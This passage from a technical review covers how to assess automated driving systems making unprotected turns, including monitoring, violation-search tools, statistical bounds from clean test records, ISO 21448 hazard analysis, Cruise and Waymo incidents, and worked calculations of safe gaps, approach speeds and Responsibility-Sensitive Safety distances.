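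These percentages count systems rather than encounters, so a system that failed to yield once counts the same as one that failed every time. The scenarios were deliberately difficult and the entrants were research systems, so the results do not show how often a commercial robotaxi would fail in ordinary traffic. They do show that failing to yield was common among these research systems and not limited to one design.

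Jian and colleagues suggest that many systems represent other road users as physical objects, without representing who has priority. This is plausible, but the monitor's data can't confirm it, because a system that represented priority correctly but misjudged the speed of an oncoming car would produce much the same data.

A monitor can also check a manoeuvre before the vehicle carries it out. *MakSafe* (Labzhaniia, Deantoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that forecasts the outcome of each choice open to the vehicle and checks each forecast separately. In the paper's example, a vehicle travelling at 5 m/s reaches the end of its lane and must continue into the left or right one. The rule is to stay more than two seconds from a collision with the vehicle ahead. Going left would satisfy the rule because the vehicle ahead in that lane is also travelling at 5 m/s, but going right would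 break it because the vehicle ahead there is travelling at only 2 m/s.

A single check takes well under a millisecond, fast enough to run while the vehicle is driving. But the tool assumes every other vehicle keeps its current acceleration, and Labzhaniia and colleagues note that "verdicts hold only under the assumed forecast". If an oncoming driver speeds up to get through before the lights change, a turn that passed the check may no longer be safe.

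### Searching for violations

Ordinary driving seldom produces the hardest cases, and engineers can't think of them all, so a violation search generates them automatically. The most common kind uses an evolutionary algorithm. It starts with random scenes, runs the ADS in each, scores the results, and then combines and alters the scenes with the best scores to make the next generation.

A search that rewards only violations tends to find the same fault repeatedly. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents EVITA, a tool that rewards interactions. It counts an interaction when a vehicle changes its planned path and another vehicle, a traffic light or a sign is the likely cause. EVITA favours scenes with many interactions of different kinds and as few vehicles as possible, which makes faults easier to diagnose. Every vehicle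 in a scene runs the driving software under test, so each reacts to the others rather than following a fixed script.

The researchers tested EVITA on Baidu Apollo, using a map of a street in Sunnyvale, California, with one junction controlled by traffic lights and another by stop signs. EVITA found 53 collisions of 14 different types. DoppelTest, an earlier tool that also uses several automated vehicles, found 30 collisions of 4 types, though the two tools produced similar numbers of interactions. EVITA also found more speeding and traffic-light violations, and slightly more failures to stop at stop signs.

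These results have two gaps for someone assessing an unprotected turn. EVITA's rule checks cover only lights, stop signs and speed limits, so if a vehicle turned across an oncoming car and forced it to brake hard, the tool would record nothing unless they collided. Cavaleri and colleagues also report that the collisions came mostly from failed overtaking, usually on straight stretches of road. The 53 collisions are good evidence that the tested version of Apollo had faults, but they tell us little about how it turns across traffic.

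Other searches start from the law. *LLM-Based Semantic Modeling and Cooperative Evolutionary Fuzzing for Traffic Violation Scenario Generation* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a large language model to turn ten traffic regulations into descriptions of scenes in which a vehicle would break them. A program then searched for versions of those scenes that made Apollo break the regulations. It also grouped laws that apply at the same place. For example, crossing a stop line on yellow and crossing it on red are different offences, but the search has to bring the vehicle to the same line for both, and only the colour of the light differs.

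The program made Apollo break all ten laws in simulation, in an average of 5.1 minutes per law. The best earlier tool did so for nine, in an average of 9.0 minutes. The test found a violating scene for every law, but it did not measure how often such scenes arise on the road. A person still has to review each scene, because the language model may have misread the law, or the scene may be one no real driver would create.

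Companies may find these methods hard to adopt. Practitioners in the industry review *From Research to Practice* (2026) considered a similar search tool promising but could not yet use it on a large scale. They can't freely alter many of their simulated scenarios, which come from recorded drives. In a simple replay of a recorded drive, an oncoming car follows its original path whatever the ADS does, so the replay can't show whether its driver would have had to brake.

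### Perception and the real vehicle

Suppose an ADS is waiting to turn right in Britain at dusk, and its cameras fail to detect an oncoming motorcycle. The ADS turns, and the motorcyclist has to swerve.

Model checking would not have predicted this, because the decision logic was correct for the input it received. A monitor that relies on the vehicle's own perception would report no breach, since the motorcycle is missing from its data. A monitor with an independent source, such as a roadside camera, could detect the breach. A search could find the fault only if the simulator generated camera images with realistic dusk lighting. Many simulators can instead give the driving software the exact position of every object, in which case the software never misses a motorcycle.

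The Chinese field test avoided part of this problem because the monitor received the movements of all road users directly rather than through the vehicles' sensors. But cameras can't see virtual cars, so the systems must have received information about the virtual traffic in some other way. The test could therefore show whether a vehicle failed to yield, but it could show very little about failures to detect other road users.

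The methods also differ in how closely a model must match the vehicle. A proof about a design applies on the road only if the program follows the design and the vehicle does what the program commands. Checking the source code removes the first assumption but not the second. If worn brakes or a slow computer delay the vehicle's response, the proof no longer describes what happens at the junction. A simulator has to reproduce the same delays. Engineers can test how well the simulator matches the vehicle by repeating some simulated scenes on a track and comparing the vehicle's path and speed with the simulation.

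Some vehicles have no separate decision logic to check. Bozga and Sifakis distinguish systems made of several modules from end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model turns sensor data into a planned path. In an end-to-end system, no particular line of code corresponds to a rule such as "do not enter while somebody is crossing". Monitoring and violation search still work because they rely only on the vehicle's behaviour.

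Monitoring doesn't require a model of the vehicle, but it does require accurate measurements. If the map places a stop line half a metre from its true position, a monitor that applies Maierhofer and colleagues' 1-metre limit can fail a driver who stopped correctly or pass one who did not. The monitor's operator should therefore measure such errors and mark a result as uncertain when the measurement is within the margin of error of the limit.

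### Reading a clean record

If a monitor checks an ADS in 300 encounters where a particular rule applies and finds no violation, the true violation rate could be zero, or it could be low enough that no violation happened to occur in those 300 encounters.

If the chance of a violation in each encounter is *p*, and the encounters are independent, the chance of 300 clean ones in a row is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 300 times. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a record this clean would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

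```
(1 − p)^300 = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%
```

A shortcut called the rule of three gives almost the same answer. With no events in *n* trials, the upper bound is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

With a bound of 1%, a fleet that meets the same situation 50,000 times a day could commit 500 violations daily and still be consistent with the test. The actual number may be lower, because 1% is the highest rate reasonably consistent with the record. To bring the bound down to one violation a day, the ADS would need about 150,000 encounters without a violation.

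The calculation depends on what counts as an encounter. If the vehicle crossed 300 junctions but met oncoming traffic at only 30 of them, the bound for yielding to oncoming traffic is about 10%, not 1%. The encounters must also resemble the driving that the claim is about, so 300 crossings on quiet Sunday mornings would be weak evidence for a claim about the evening rush hour.

Independence is a particular problem in simulation, where running the same scene 300 times may amount to one test and small changes to the scene may add little more. Passing a test in one scene also does not mean that a vehicle is safe in similar scenes. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes a search that started from scenarios in which two research driving systems had not previously failed. The search found 291 new collisions in 2,386 test cases, about one in eight.

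The rule of three does not apply to a violation search, because the search chooses each scene based on earlier results, so the scenes are neither independent nor typical of the road. A search that finds no violation does not give a violation rate, but it is still worth reporting, along with how long it ran, the conditions it varied and the faults the same tool has found in other systems.

Missed violations weaken the bound further. If tests with known violations show that a monitor detects only 80% of them, the 1% bound applies only to the violations it can detect, and the bound on all violations rises to about 1.25%. After a software update, the count has to start again from zero unless engineers can show that the update leaves the vehicle's behaviour in these encounters unchanged.

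## Listing the dangers that rule-following leaves

An ADS can satisfy every formula for a turn across oncoming traffic and still hurt someone. An assessor therefore has to go through the turn again and identify what could cause harm at each step even if the ADS follows every rule.

### Hazards without a fault

Two international standards address hazards in vehicles' electronic systems. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a camera that stops working. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken. For example, a working system may misperceive its surroundings or make a decision that people nearby don't expect.

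ISO 21448 traces these hazards to two kinds of insufficiency. A specification insufficiency is an omission or mistake in the description of what the vehicle should do. For example, the description might tell the ADS to wait for a safe gap but not what to do if the lights change while it waits. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) gives the example of a front radar's short range.

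Either kind of insufficiency can go unnoticed for years. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) explains that an insufficiency leads to hazardous behaviour only when particular conditions in the scene, called triggering conditions, activate it. For example, a short-range radar may do no harm at a junction until a fast motorcycle approaches.

One way to search for such combinations is Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed in 2004. According to *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (2017), STPA finds more causes than traditional techniques do, and many of them involve no component failure. *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024) uses STPA to identify the triggering conditions of ISO 21448.

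The analyst first lists the accidents to prevent and draws a diagram of what controls what. The next step is to take each command in the diagram and consider four ways it could be unsafe. For the command "make the turn", these are:

- **The ADS does not give it.** The vehicle stays in the middle of the junction after the lights change, and crossing traffic sets off towards it.
- **The ADS gives it when it should not.** The vehicle turns while a motorcycle is approaching behind a queue.
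- **The ADS gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order.** The vehicle starts turning before it has checked the exit.
- **The ADS stops it too soon or continues it too long.** The vehicle brakes halfway through and blocks the oncoming lane.

Finally, the analyst works out how each of these could come about.

### Going through the turn

The table lists the answers to the assessor's question for each of the five steps of the turn, sorted into four classes. The classes organise the findings and do not come from ISO 21448.

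| Step | What could cause harm | Class |
|---|---|---|
| See | A van hides an oncoming cyclist, so the ADS treats the lane as empty | Right rule, wrong facts or prediction |
| Predict | An oncoming driver signals a turn but goes straight on | Right rule, wrong facts or prediction |
| Wait | Two vehicles each wait for the other, and no rule decides between them | Rules silent or vague |
| Commit | An oncoming driver runs the red light as the ADS finishes its turn | Others break the rules |
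| Clear | The ADS stops for a pedestrian at the exit, with its rear still in the oncoming lane | Compliant action creates danger or obstruction |

In the "see" row, the ADS passes a check that relies on its own data, though a court might later find that it failed to yield to the cyclist.

A single crash can have causes in several classes. The assessor should make an entry for each cause rather than each crash, because the causes need different remedies. For example, better prediction does not fix a gap in the rules.

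### Other road users break the rules

In ISO 21448's terms, another driver's violation is a triggering condition. The insufficiency is in an ADS that relied on that driver to obey.

In *SinD 2.0*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) used drones to film six signalised junctions in four Chinese cities to find out how common violations are. They recorded about 53,000 road users over 22.8 hours and compared each road user's path with a map and the state of the lights. All six junctions have unprotected left turns.

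An assumption about how often road users obey the rules may be reasonable in one city and dangerous in another, even if the written rules are the same. At one junction in Chongqing, the rate of red-light running by motor vehicles was 18.06%. In Tianjin, the rate for non-motorised vehicles, such as bicycles, was 41.71%. The share of pedestrians' paths outside the marked crossings ranged from 8.94% in Changchun to 57.70% in Tianjin.

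These rates are better for choosing test scenes than for calculating risk. A program assigned the violation labels, and Li and colleagues have not yet done a large manual audit of them. An error in the map, or in matching a lane to its signal, can produce a false violation. A car that crosses the line just after the light turns red also gets the same label as one that crosses in the middle of the red phase, although the second is usually much more dangerous.

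Violation rates don't show why people fail to yield. Data on human drivers in the United States suggests that many of those who fail to yield never saw the other vehicle. *Crash Factors in Intersection-Related Crashes* (Choi, 2010) analysed crashes from 2005 to 2007 that investigators had studied at the scene for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator. The investigators generally gave each crash one "critical reason", the immediate reason for the event that made the crash unavoidable.

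The study covers crashes in which that event was a vehicle turning or crossing at a junction. Left turns made up about three-fifths of them. The critical reason lay with a driver in an estimated 756,570 crashes, and these were the most common reasons:

| Critical reason | Share of these crashes |
|---|---|
| Inadequate surveillance: the driver did not look, or looked and did not see | 44.1% |
| False assumption about what someone else would do | 8.4% |
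| Turning with an obstructed view | 7.8% |
| Illegal manoeuvre | 6.8% |
| Distraction inside the vehicle | 5.7% |
| Misjudging a gap or another vehicle's speed | 5.5% |

Failures to look were about six and a half times as common as illegal manoeuvres, the category closest to deliberate violations. The share of drivers who broke a rule may be higher than 6.8%, because a driver who turns without looking and hits an oncoming car has usually also failed to yield, though not on purpose. Some illegal manoeuvres are also unintentional.

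Choi warns that the critical reason is subjective, does not establish fault, and may not establish the cause. The data also leave out crashes between midnight and 6 a.m. and crashes in which no passenger vehicle needed towing.

Even so, the difference is large enough to affect how an ADS should treat a driver who may not yield. A driver who jumps a light on purpose may be watching the traffic and ready to brake, but one who hasn't seen the ADS will not react to it, so the ADS can't count on that driver to help avoid a collision.

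### The rules are silent or vague

Nobody has priority at a British junction where the traffic lights have failed. Rule 176 of The Highway Code tells drivers only to "proceed with great care", so they have to work out among themselves who goes first.

California law is more specific but still incomplete. When two vehicles reach an all-way stop at the same time, the California Vehicle Code's *Section 21800* (2024) gives priority to the one on the right. But if four vehicles arrive together, one from each direction, each has another on its right, so applying the rule to each pair would make all four wait.

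Vehicles at a junction can deadlock when each is waiting for another to move. Human drivers usually resolve this with a wave or by edging forward, but automated vehicles may remain stuck. *STCLocker* (2025) describes a way to detect such deadlocks by drawing an arrow from each vehicle to the one it is waiting for. If the arrows form a closed loop, no vehicle in the loop can move until another does. *CoSafe* (2026) gives an example in which two automated vehicles stall at a junction without signals because their planned paths overlap. Neither vehicle has broken a priority rule, and testing either one alone might not reveal the problem.

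Encounters between more than two road users are common. Li and colleagues counted the road users who were close together on potentially conflicting paths. At least three were involved in 54.04% of the recorded moments of interaction at a skewed junction in Chongqing, and in 34.18% even in Tianjin, where pairs were most dominant.

A vehicle and a pedestrian can also end up waiting for each other. The longest crossing Li and colleagues observed in Xi'an was 35.2 metres, with no marked refuge in the middle. Walking it at 1.2 m/s takes about 29 seconds, long enough for the lights to change. Of 1,447 pedestrians, cyclists and similar road users tracked there, 266 spent at least three seconds moving slowly or standing in the centre of the junction. An ADS that detects someone standing there has to yield, but that person may be waiting for the ADS to pass. The duty to yield does not specify how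 long the ADS should wait or how it should show that it is waiting.

Other rules cover the situation but do not specify the standard of behaviour required. Sartor and colleagues point out that most Highway Code rules without a MUST describe what a good driver does, rather than explicitly requiring or prohibiting anything. Even a speed limit sets only a maximum and does not determine how slowly to go.

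In January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. According to Understanding AI, it had braked from 17 mph to 6 mph before the impact. The speed limit was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone began 40 feet away, and parents were dropping off their children. The robotaxi was within the limit, but 17 mph may still have been too fast.

Where the law leaves open how the vehicle should behave, the assessor should ask the developer to explain its choice in writing. Otherwise the assessor cannot tell whether the developer intended the behaviour or programmed it by accident.

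### The right rule, applied to wrong facts or a wrong prediction

An ADS doesn't become inattentive, but some other human errors have direct counterparts in software. Among these, false assumptions, obstructed views and misjudged gaps or speeds together account for 21.7% of the crashes in Choi's data.

The June 2022 crash, in which a speeding car hit a Cruise robotaxi partway through an unprotected left turn, belongs mainly in this class. According to Cruise, the software predicted that the car would turn right from its right-turn lane, into the robotaxi's path, so an emergency feature called the reflexive planner braked the robotaxi. The car went straight instead and hit the robotaxi's right rear side.

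The software had predicted that the driver would obey the lane marking, although the driver was already ignoring the speed limit. The car's speed, about 40 mph, was also evidence against a right turn. Taking a curve with a 15-metre radius at that speed would require a sideways acceleration of about 21 m/s², roughly twice what ordinary tyres can provide, so the driver would have had to slow sharply first. Cruise did not report how far away the car was or whether it was braking, so the prediction may have been reasonable when the software made it.

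The choice of response matters as much as the prediction. Braking would have left the other car room if it had turned right, but it went straight on, and braking left the robotaxi in its way. An assessor should therefore ask what happens if the most likely prediction is wrong, and whether another response would have been acceptable in both cases. Cruise argued that the ADS had to choose between two risks and took the one less likely to lead to a serious collision. Cruise also determined that its updated software would have taken a different path and avoided the crash, but this finding applies to only one event.

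Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022) explains that NHTSA suggested a recall notice as the way to inform the public. Cruise did not present the filing as an admission that its software was at fault, but it did acknowledge that the earlier software may not have correctly predicted the other driver's sudden change of path or reacted to it sufficiently.

Predictions can also fail when a vehicle moves to a new city. Li and colleagues measured the gaps that drivers accepted when they turned ahead of an opposing vehicle. The median gap was 3.60 seconds in Changchun and 7.55 seconds at one junction in Chongqing, although the Chongqing sample was small. The layout of the junction may explain part of the difference. An ADS that has learned from the Chongqing junction may expect a driver in Changchun to wait when that driver is about to turn across its path.

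Sometimes the ADS can't predict what another road user will do because it can't see them. Li and colleagues found 1,286 scenes in which one road user hid another who was about to cross the path of the vehicle under study. Their data came from a drone, so they include people whom a vehicle's own sensors would have missed. Such scenes are therefore useful for testing whether an ADS allows for what it can't see, for example by slowing beside a stationary queue.

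### The compliant action creates danger or obstruction

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. California drivers must stop at a signal that isn't working, and may then proceed with caution when it is safe. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's vehicles treat dark signals as four-way stops but sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. The vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and the waiting vehicles added to the congestion.

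The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that more than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. Waymo's data showed nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, according to *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). The stoppage count is more plausible than the vehicle count, because a robotaxi could stall more than once and Waymo's whole fleet, spread over five metropolitan areas, had only a little over 2,500 vehicles (Cyprus Mail, *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, 2026).

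The SFCTA reports that people had to retrieve vehicles by hand at least 63 times. Stalled robotaxis delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

A vehicle that stops at a dark traffic signal and waits until it is sure it can proceed obeys the dark-signal rule, however long it waits. It may break other laws by blocking the road, but a monitor that checks only the dark-signal rule would pass every such stop. Philip Koopman, an expert on automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that autonomous vehicles are generally programmed to stop when they are unsure. Stopping is often sensible for one vehicle on a quiet street, but it can be dangerous when hundreds of vehicles do it at once in the path of the emergency services.

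Accounts of the cause differ. Waymo blamed the backlog, and told a city hearing in March 2026 that about 70 remote staff are on duty at any time for its entire fleet. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports that the mobile network also failed and vehicles lost contact with their base. More staff would shorten a backlog but would not help a vehicle that can't reach them. Either way, the hazard falls within the scope of ISO 21448, which includes remote assistance that can affect a vehicle's decisions.

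A compliant stop can also create danger for the traffic behind. On 27 August 2026 a Waymo with nobody inside stopped at a junction in Denver, Colorado. A driver hit a car stopped behind it and pushed that car into the Waymo. Nobody was seriously hurt. Waymo said its vehicle had yielded to a pedestrian waiting to cross, according to the Denver newspaper Westword. The junction has no marked crosswalk or stop sign, but state law requires drivers to yield to pedestrians at all junctions.

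The two human drivers said the Waymo had stopped suddenly for no apparent reason, and one said nobody was crossing. Police cited the driver who caused the first impact for following too closely, and found no indication that the Waymo had caused the crash. The car directly behind the Waymo had stopped in time, which suggests the Waymo did not brake too hard for an attentive driver to avoid hitting it. But drivers who don't notice a pedestrian at the kerb may not expect a stop there. An ADS could reduce this risk by slowing earlier and more gradually, while still yielding.

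Stopping in the wrong place can be dangerous too. In December 2025, a Waymo turning right in Palo Alto, California, stopped in the crosswalk to yield to a cyclist who was crossing against a red light. The cyclist rode into its side and suffered minor injuries. Understanding AI notes that the collision might not have happened if the Waymo had kept moving.

### How often Waymo's caution leads to crashes

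The Denver and Palo Alto crashes could be unusual, so a larger set is useful. Understanding AI's review of 78 serious Waymo crashes covers reports from 15 August 2025 to 16 March 2026. A single journalist read the reports that Waymo had submitted to NHTSA and selected crashes of driverless vehicles that caused an injury or set off an airbag. The journalist then classified the crashes by what hit what and considered whether the Waymo might have made a mistake.

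| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind | 48 |
| Another vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from a different direction | 12 |
| Someone crashed into a moving Waymo | 12 |
| Other vehicles crashed without touching the Waymo | 2 |
| Responsibility was mixed or unclear | 4 |

In 24 of the 48 crashes from behind, the Waymo had stopped at a stop sign or traffic light. Another 13 involved a moving Waymo, and in six the Waymo was yielding to a pedestrian or another vehicle, as in Denver. The rest involved passenger stops and, in one case, a line of stopped cars.

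The 24 crashes at signs and lights are weak evidence of excessive caution, because a human driver would also have had to stop. The six crashes while yielding are more relevant, but they are only about 8% of the total, and some of those stops were probably unavoidable. To find out whether Waymos are hit from behind unusually often, one would have to compare their crash rate with that of human drivers on similar roads.

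Some of the other crashes show the danger from people who break the rules. In three of them, another driver turned left across a Waymo's path, which is the reverse of the running example. In three more, a car or bicycle hit the side of a Waymo at a junction.

Waymo's possible mistakes were mostly of excessive caution, and some may have begun with incorrect information. In one crash, a Waymo was hit from behind after stopping for a possible emergency vehicle that it had detected nearby, which may not have existed. The only crash in which a moving Waymo hit someone and could plausibly share the blame was the one with the child in Santa Monica.

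These conclusions rest on one person's reading of descriptions that Waymo wrote. The selection also leaves out harm without a crash. The San Francisco blackout happened during the review period, but a robotaxi that delayed an ambulance would not appear among the 78 cases, because no airbag would have deployed. An assessor who listed dangers only from crash reports would miss such delays.

### Dangers missing from the list

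ISO 21448 divides scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether anyone has identified them. The assessor can examine known hazards one by one. For unknown hazards, the best available evidence is that people find fewer new ones as they keep searching, though this depends on where they look.

The blackout shows that a list can include a danger but miss its effect on a whole fleet. Waymo had designed for dark signals, and its confirmation procedure had worked in smaller outages. But it had not adequately prepared for a large number of dark signals at once, with all its vehicles relying on the same remote staff. Each entry on the list should therefore also cover what happens if the whole fleet meets that condition at the same time. Koopman argued in the Cyprus Mail article that regulators should now require proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake, which could cause similar problems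 on a larger scale.

After the blackout, Waymo began giving its vehicles information about regional power outages so that they would cross dark junctions more decisively. This addresses one triggering condition. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that stalled Waymos again contributed to gridlock during the city's Fourth of July celebrations in 2026. The list should therefore include crowds and road closures as well as power cuts, and the combinations in which they are likely to occur.

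Once a danger is on the list, engineers can look for it in recorded traffic and build tests around it. Li and colleagues did this for scenes in which two road users were close to colliding. A rule-based driving program collided in 3.0% of ordinary scenes and 30.3% of the selected ones. Neither figure is a realistic crash rate, because the tests replayed recorded traffic that could not react to the program. But testing on ordinary scenes alone would have hidden most of the program's difficulty with close encounters.

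## Calculating a safe gap and a safe approach speed

The dangers of an unprotected turn include an oncoming driver who is speeding and a road user hidden behind a van. In both cases, engineers can use school-level mechanics to calculate how much room the ADS needs. Deciding what to assume about other people is harder, because a turn that is safe under one assumption can end in a crash under another.

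### The gap for the turn

Suppose the ADS is waiting at rest in the middle of a junction and must travel 14 m before its rear bumper leaves the oncoming lane. It accelerates at a constant 2 m/s². A vehicle starting from rest covers ½at² metres in t seconds, so the time it needs is:

```
t = √(2 × 14 / 2) = √14 ≈ 3.7 s
```

With a gap of exactly 3.7 s, the oncoming car would pass just behind the ADS's rear bumper. Adding a margin of 1.5 s makes the required gap 5.2 s. Oncoming traffic at 13.4 m/s (30 mph) covers 70 m in that time, so the ADS can turn if the nearest oncoming car is at least 70 m from the area where their paths cross.

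This result rests on four assumptions:

- The ADS starts moving as soon as it decides to, and accelerates at 2 m/s² throughout. It would finish the turn at 7.5 m/s, which is brisk for a tight corner. Limiting its speed to 5 m/s would add about 0.3 s.
- The ADS measures the distance to the oncoming car correctly.
- Nobody is blocking the exit.
- The oncoming driver stays at 13.4 m/s.

The last assumption is the weakest. A car 70 m away at 20 m/s (45 mph) arrives in 3.5 s, when the ADS still has almost 2 m to go. The decision that left a comfortable margin now leads to a collision unless someone reacts. If the other driver reacts within 1.5 s and brakes at 2 m/s², the car narrowly misses the ADS, but a driver who has not seen the ADS will not brake.

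The ADS can avoid this error by using the car's measured speed instead of the speed limit. At 20 m/s, a 5.2 s gap is 105 m long, so the ADS would wait. But the car's speed can change after it is measured. If a driver 70 m away is doing 13.4 m/s and accelerates at 2 m/s² to beat the lights, the car arrives in 4.0 s, which leaves only 0.3 s of the 1.5 s margin.

### The approach speed when something blocks the view

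Now suppose the ADS is driving straight towards a junction where a wall or a queue hides part of the road. It can stop in time if:

```
v·r + v²/(2b) ≤ d
```

Here v is the vehicle's speed, r is the time before the brakes act, b is its braking rate, and d is its distance from the possible collision point when a hidden road user comes into view. The first term is the distance the vehicle covers before braking, and the second is the distance it covers while braking.

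Take r = 0.5 s, b = 6 m/s² and d = 15 m. At 13.4 m/s, which is lawful on a 30 mph road, the ADS needs 21.7 m to stop. It covers 6.7 m before it brakes, which leaves 8.3 m for braking, so it hits the obstacle at:

```
√(13.4² − 2 × 6 × 8.3) ≈ 8.9 m/s
```

Solving the inequality for v gives the highest speed at which it can stop:

```
v = −b·r + √(b²r² + 2bd) = −3 + √189 ≈ 10.7 m/s
```

Slowing by 2.7 m/s, about 6 mph, therefore allows the vehicle to stop rather than have a serious collision. The Uber that crashed in Tempe was passing a queue at 38 mph, or 17 m/s. At that speed, a vehicle with the same r and b needs a view of about 33 m.

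The calculation assumes a dry, level road, full braking from the end of the reaction time, and sensors that detect the road user immediately. On a wet road where the ADS can brake at only 3 m/s², the highest safe speed falls to 8.1 m/s. The formula covers only what the ADS might hit, so a car could still hit the ADS after it has stopped.

Bozga and Sifakis define two distances that an ADS needs to know. Frontal visibility is how far it can see along its own route, and lateral visibility is how far from the junction it can see traffic arriving on another road. In the unprotected turn, lateral visibility is the view up the oncoming lane. If a van limits that view to 40 m, a motorcycle just out of sight, travelling at 13.4 m/s, would arrive in 3.0 s, before the ADS could clear the lane. The ADS should creep forward, without entering the lane, until it can see 70 m.

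### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

These formulas cover two situations, and a vehicle meets many more. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed a general model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The three worked at Mobileye, a company that develops driver assistance and automated driving technology. They turned the legal duty of care into five rules:

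1. Do not hit someone from behind.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Priority is given, not taken.
4. Be careful where visibility is limited.
5. If you can avoid a crash without causing another one, you must.

The first rule becomes a minimum distance between two vehicles travelling in the same direction:

```
d_min = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)
```

If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero. The speeds of the rear and front vehicles are v_r and v_f. The formula describes a bad case in which the front vehicle suddenly brakes at b_max, while the rear one accelerates at rate a for its response time ρ and then brakes at only b_min. For example, if both vehicles are travelling at 13.4 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s², the minimum distance is about 22 m. Below that distance, RSS classes the situation as dangerous. The rear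 vehicle must then make the "proper response", which is to start braking at b_min or harder within the response time and continue until the distance is safe again.

At a junction the vehicles follow different paths, so neither is simply behind the other. RSS treats the distance between them as safe if any one of these conditions holds:

- The vehicle without priority can still stop before it enters the other's path.
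- If the vehicle nearer the crossing area brakes hard, the other can still stop behind it.
- If both vehicles brake after the response time, they cannot reach any shared point at the same moment.

An ADS waiting to turn meets the first condition. Once it commits, it can no longer stop outside the oncoming lane and usually has to rely on the second condition, which means the oncoming driver must be able to stop. Suppose the oncoming car is travelling at 13.4 m/s, accelerates at 2 m/s² for a response time of 1.5 s and then brakes at 4 m/s². It needs 56 m to stop, so RSS would accept a turn when the car is 56 m away, which is less than the 70 m calculated earlier. If the car is travelling at 20 m/s, it needs 98 m, so RSS would refuse the turn at 70 m.

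A turn can therefore pass an RSS check even if it makes a driver with priority brake. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues intended this. They argue that a vehicle without priority should be able to merge if the other vehicle can stop in time, and that this will be crucial in dense traffic. But traffic law may require the turning vehicle to yield, so passing an RSS check is not evidence of rule compliance, and a developer needs to check both RSS and the traffic rules.

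The third rule limits what an ADS may do when it has priority. In Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' example, a car is stuck in a junction after its light has turned red. An approaching car with a green light has priority, but must still brake if it has enough distance to do so. The same applies when a pedestrian steps out against a red signal.

When an ADS does not know which route another vehicle will take, RSS requires it to check and respond to every possible route. Under RSS, the software in the 2022 Cruise crash would have had to allow for the oncoming car going straight on as well as turning right.

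Where the view is blocked, RSS requires the ADS to assume that any hidden spot may contain a road user moving at any speed up to a reasonable limit, which depends on the place and on who has priority. Without this limit, a car could never pull out from behind a building, because the ADS would always have to assume that a hidden car might be moving fast enough to hit it. The ADS must also consider that others may not see it, and keep its own speed reasonable.

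RSS is less cautious about hidden pedestrians than the stopping formula is. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow a vehicle to assume that a person behind a parked car will not jump out. The stopping formula does not include this assumption, so a vehicle that follows it would drive more slowly near a school, for example, than RSS requires.

### What the proof guarantees

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that if all road users follow the RSS rules, no collisions occur. The proof is by induction, starting from a moment when two vehicles are a safe distance apart. Before they can collide, the distance must become unsafe. At that point both make the proper response, and the minimum distances are long enough for the vehicles to stop or return to a safe distance without colliding. The same reasoning applies the next time the distance becomes unsafe. With several vehicles nearby, the ADS calculates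 a response to each and obeys the strictest limit.

The guarantee fails if any of its assumptions fails:

- Every road user makes the proper response.
- Nobody brakes harder, accelerates faster or reacts more slowly than the chosen values allow.
- The ADS perceives the road correctly, and its hardware and software work.

If the ADS is the only road user following the rules, the guarantee is weaker. The ADS won't hit a vehicle from behind as long as that vehicle doesn't brake harder than b_max or reverse. In other conflicts it may still crash, but under RSS it will not be responsible. The fifth rule requires it to take evasive action when someone else misbehaves, but there is no guarantee that it will have room.

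When views are blocked, a crash can happen without anyone in the collision being responsible for it. In one example, a car swerves at the last moment around a stationary vehicle, and the car behind, which could not see the stationary vehicle, hits it. The driver who swerved responded too late but was not in the collision. Responsibility is therefore a poor substitute for risk in a safety case, which has to count this crash whoever caused it.

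Later work checked parts of the model by computer. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof, to show that RSS prevents collisions. The proof covers only movement along a lane. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (Haydon, Bondu and colleagues, 2023) studied a right turn across oncoming traffic. Its program calculated the positions and speeds from which the turning vehicle could avoid a collision by braking as hard as possible, whatever the oncoming vehicle did within set limits.

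They then simulated 2,916 combinations of starting position and speed, with eight versions of the oncoming driver's behaviour for each. None of the 2,296 combinations that met the condition led to a collision. Of the 620 that did not meet it, 558 led to a collision in at least one version and 62 never did.

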